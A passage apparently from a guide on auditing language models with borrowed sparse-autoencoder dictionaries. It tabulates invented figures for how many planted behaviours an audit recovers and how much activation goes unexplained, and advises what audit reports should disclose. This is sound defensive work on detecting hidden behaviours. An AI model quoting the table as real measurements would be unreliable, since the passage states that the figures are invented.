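Most targets will fall between the easy case and the hopeless one, so a reader needs to know how far to trust a borrowed tool. Four items cover most of this. The figures here are invented:

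| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference set | Four base models from three developers, 1–4 billion parameters, mostly English text; three seeds |
| Distance of the target | Linear-map retrieval of 62% on the audit's own prompts, middle layer; test models ranged from 55% to 98% |
| Tested recall | 22 of 40 planted behaviours in a similarly distant model (95% interval 0.40–0.69); 33 of 40 with a dedicated dictionary |
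| Unexplained activation | 21% on web text and 38% on the audit transcripts; 17% and 20% with a dedicated dictionary |

An audit report should name its reference models so that readers can see whether several are related and whether any could have had the feature in question. It should also name the version of the target model that the activations came from, since this is often not the version the developer releases.

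Distance is useful only alongside the range of the test models, because the recall figure doesn't apply outside it.

Auditors should report unexplained activation separately for each kind of text. The Qwen2.5 dictionary in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* left 28% of the variance unexplained on general web text and 65% on Japanese. In the invented example, the most worrying result in the table is the borrowed dictionary's rise from 21% to 38% on the audit transcripts. The dedicated dictionary shows almost no rise, so the borrowed one probably lacks something the target model uses in the situations under investigation.
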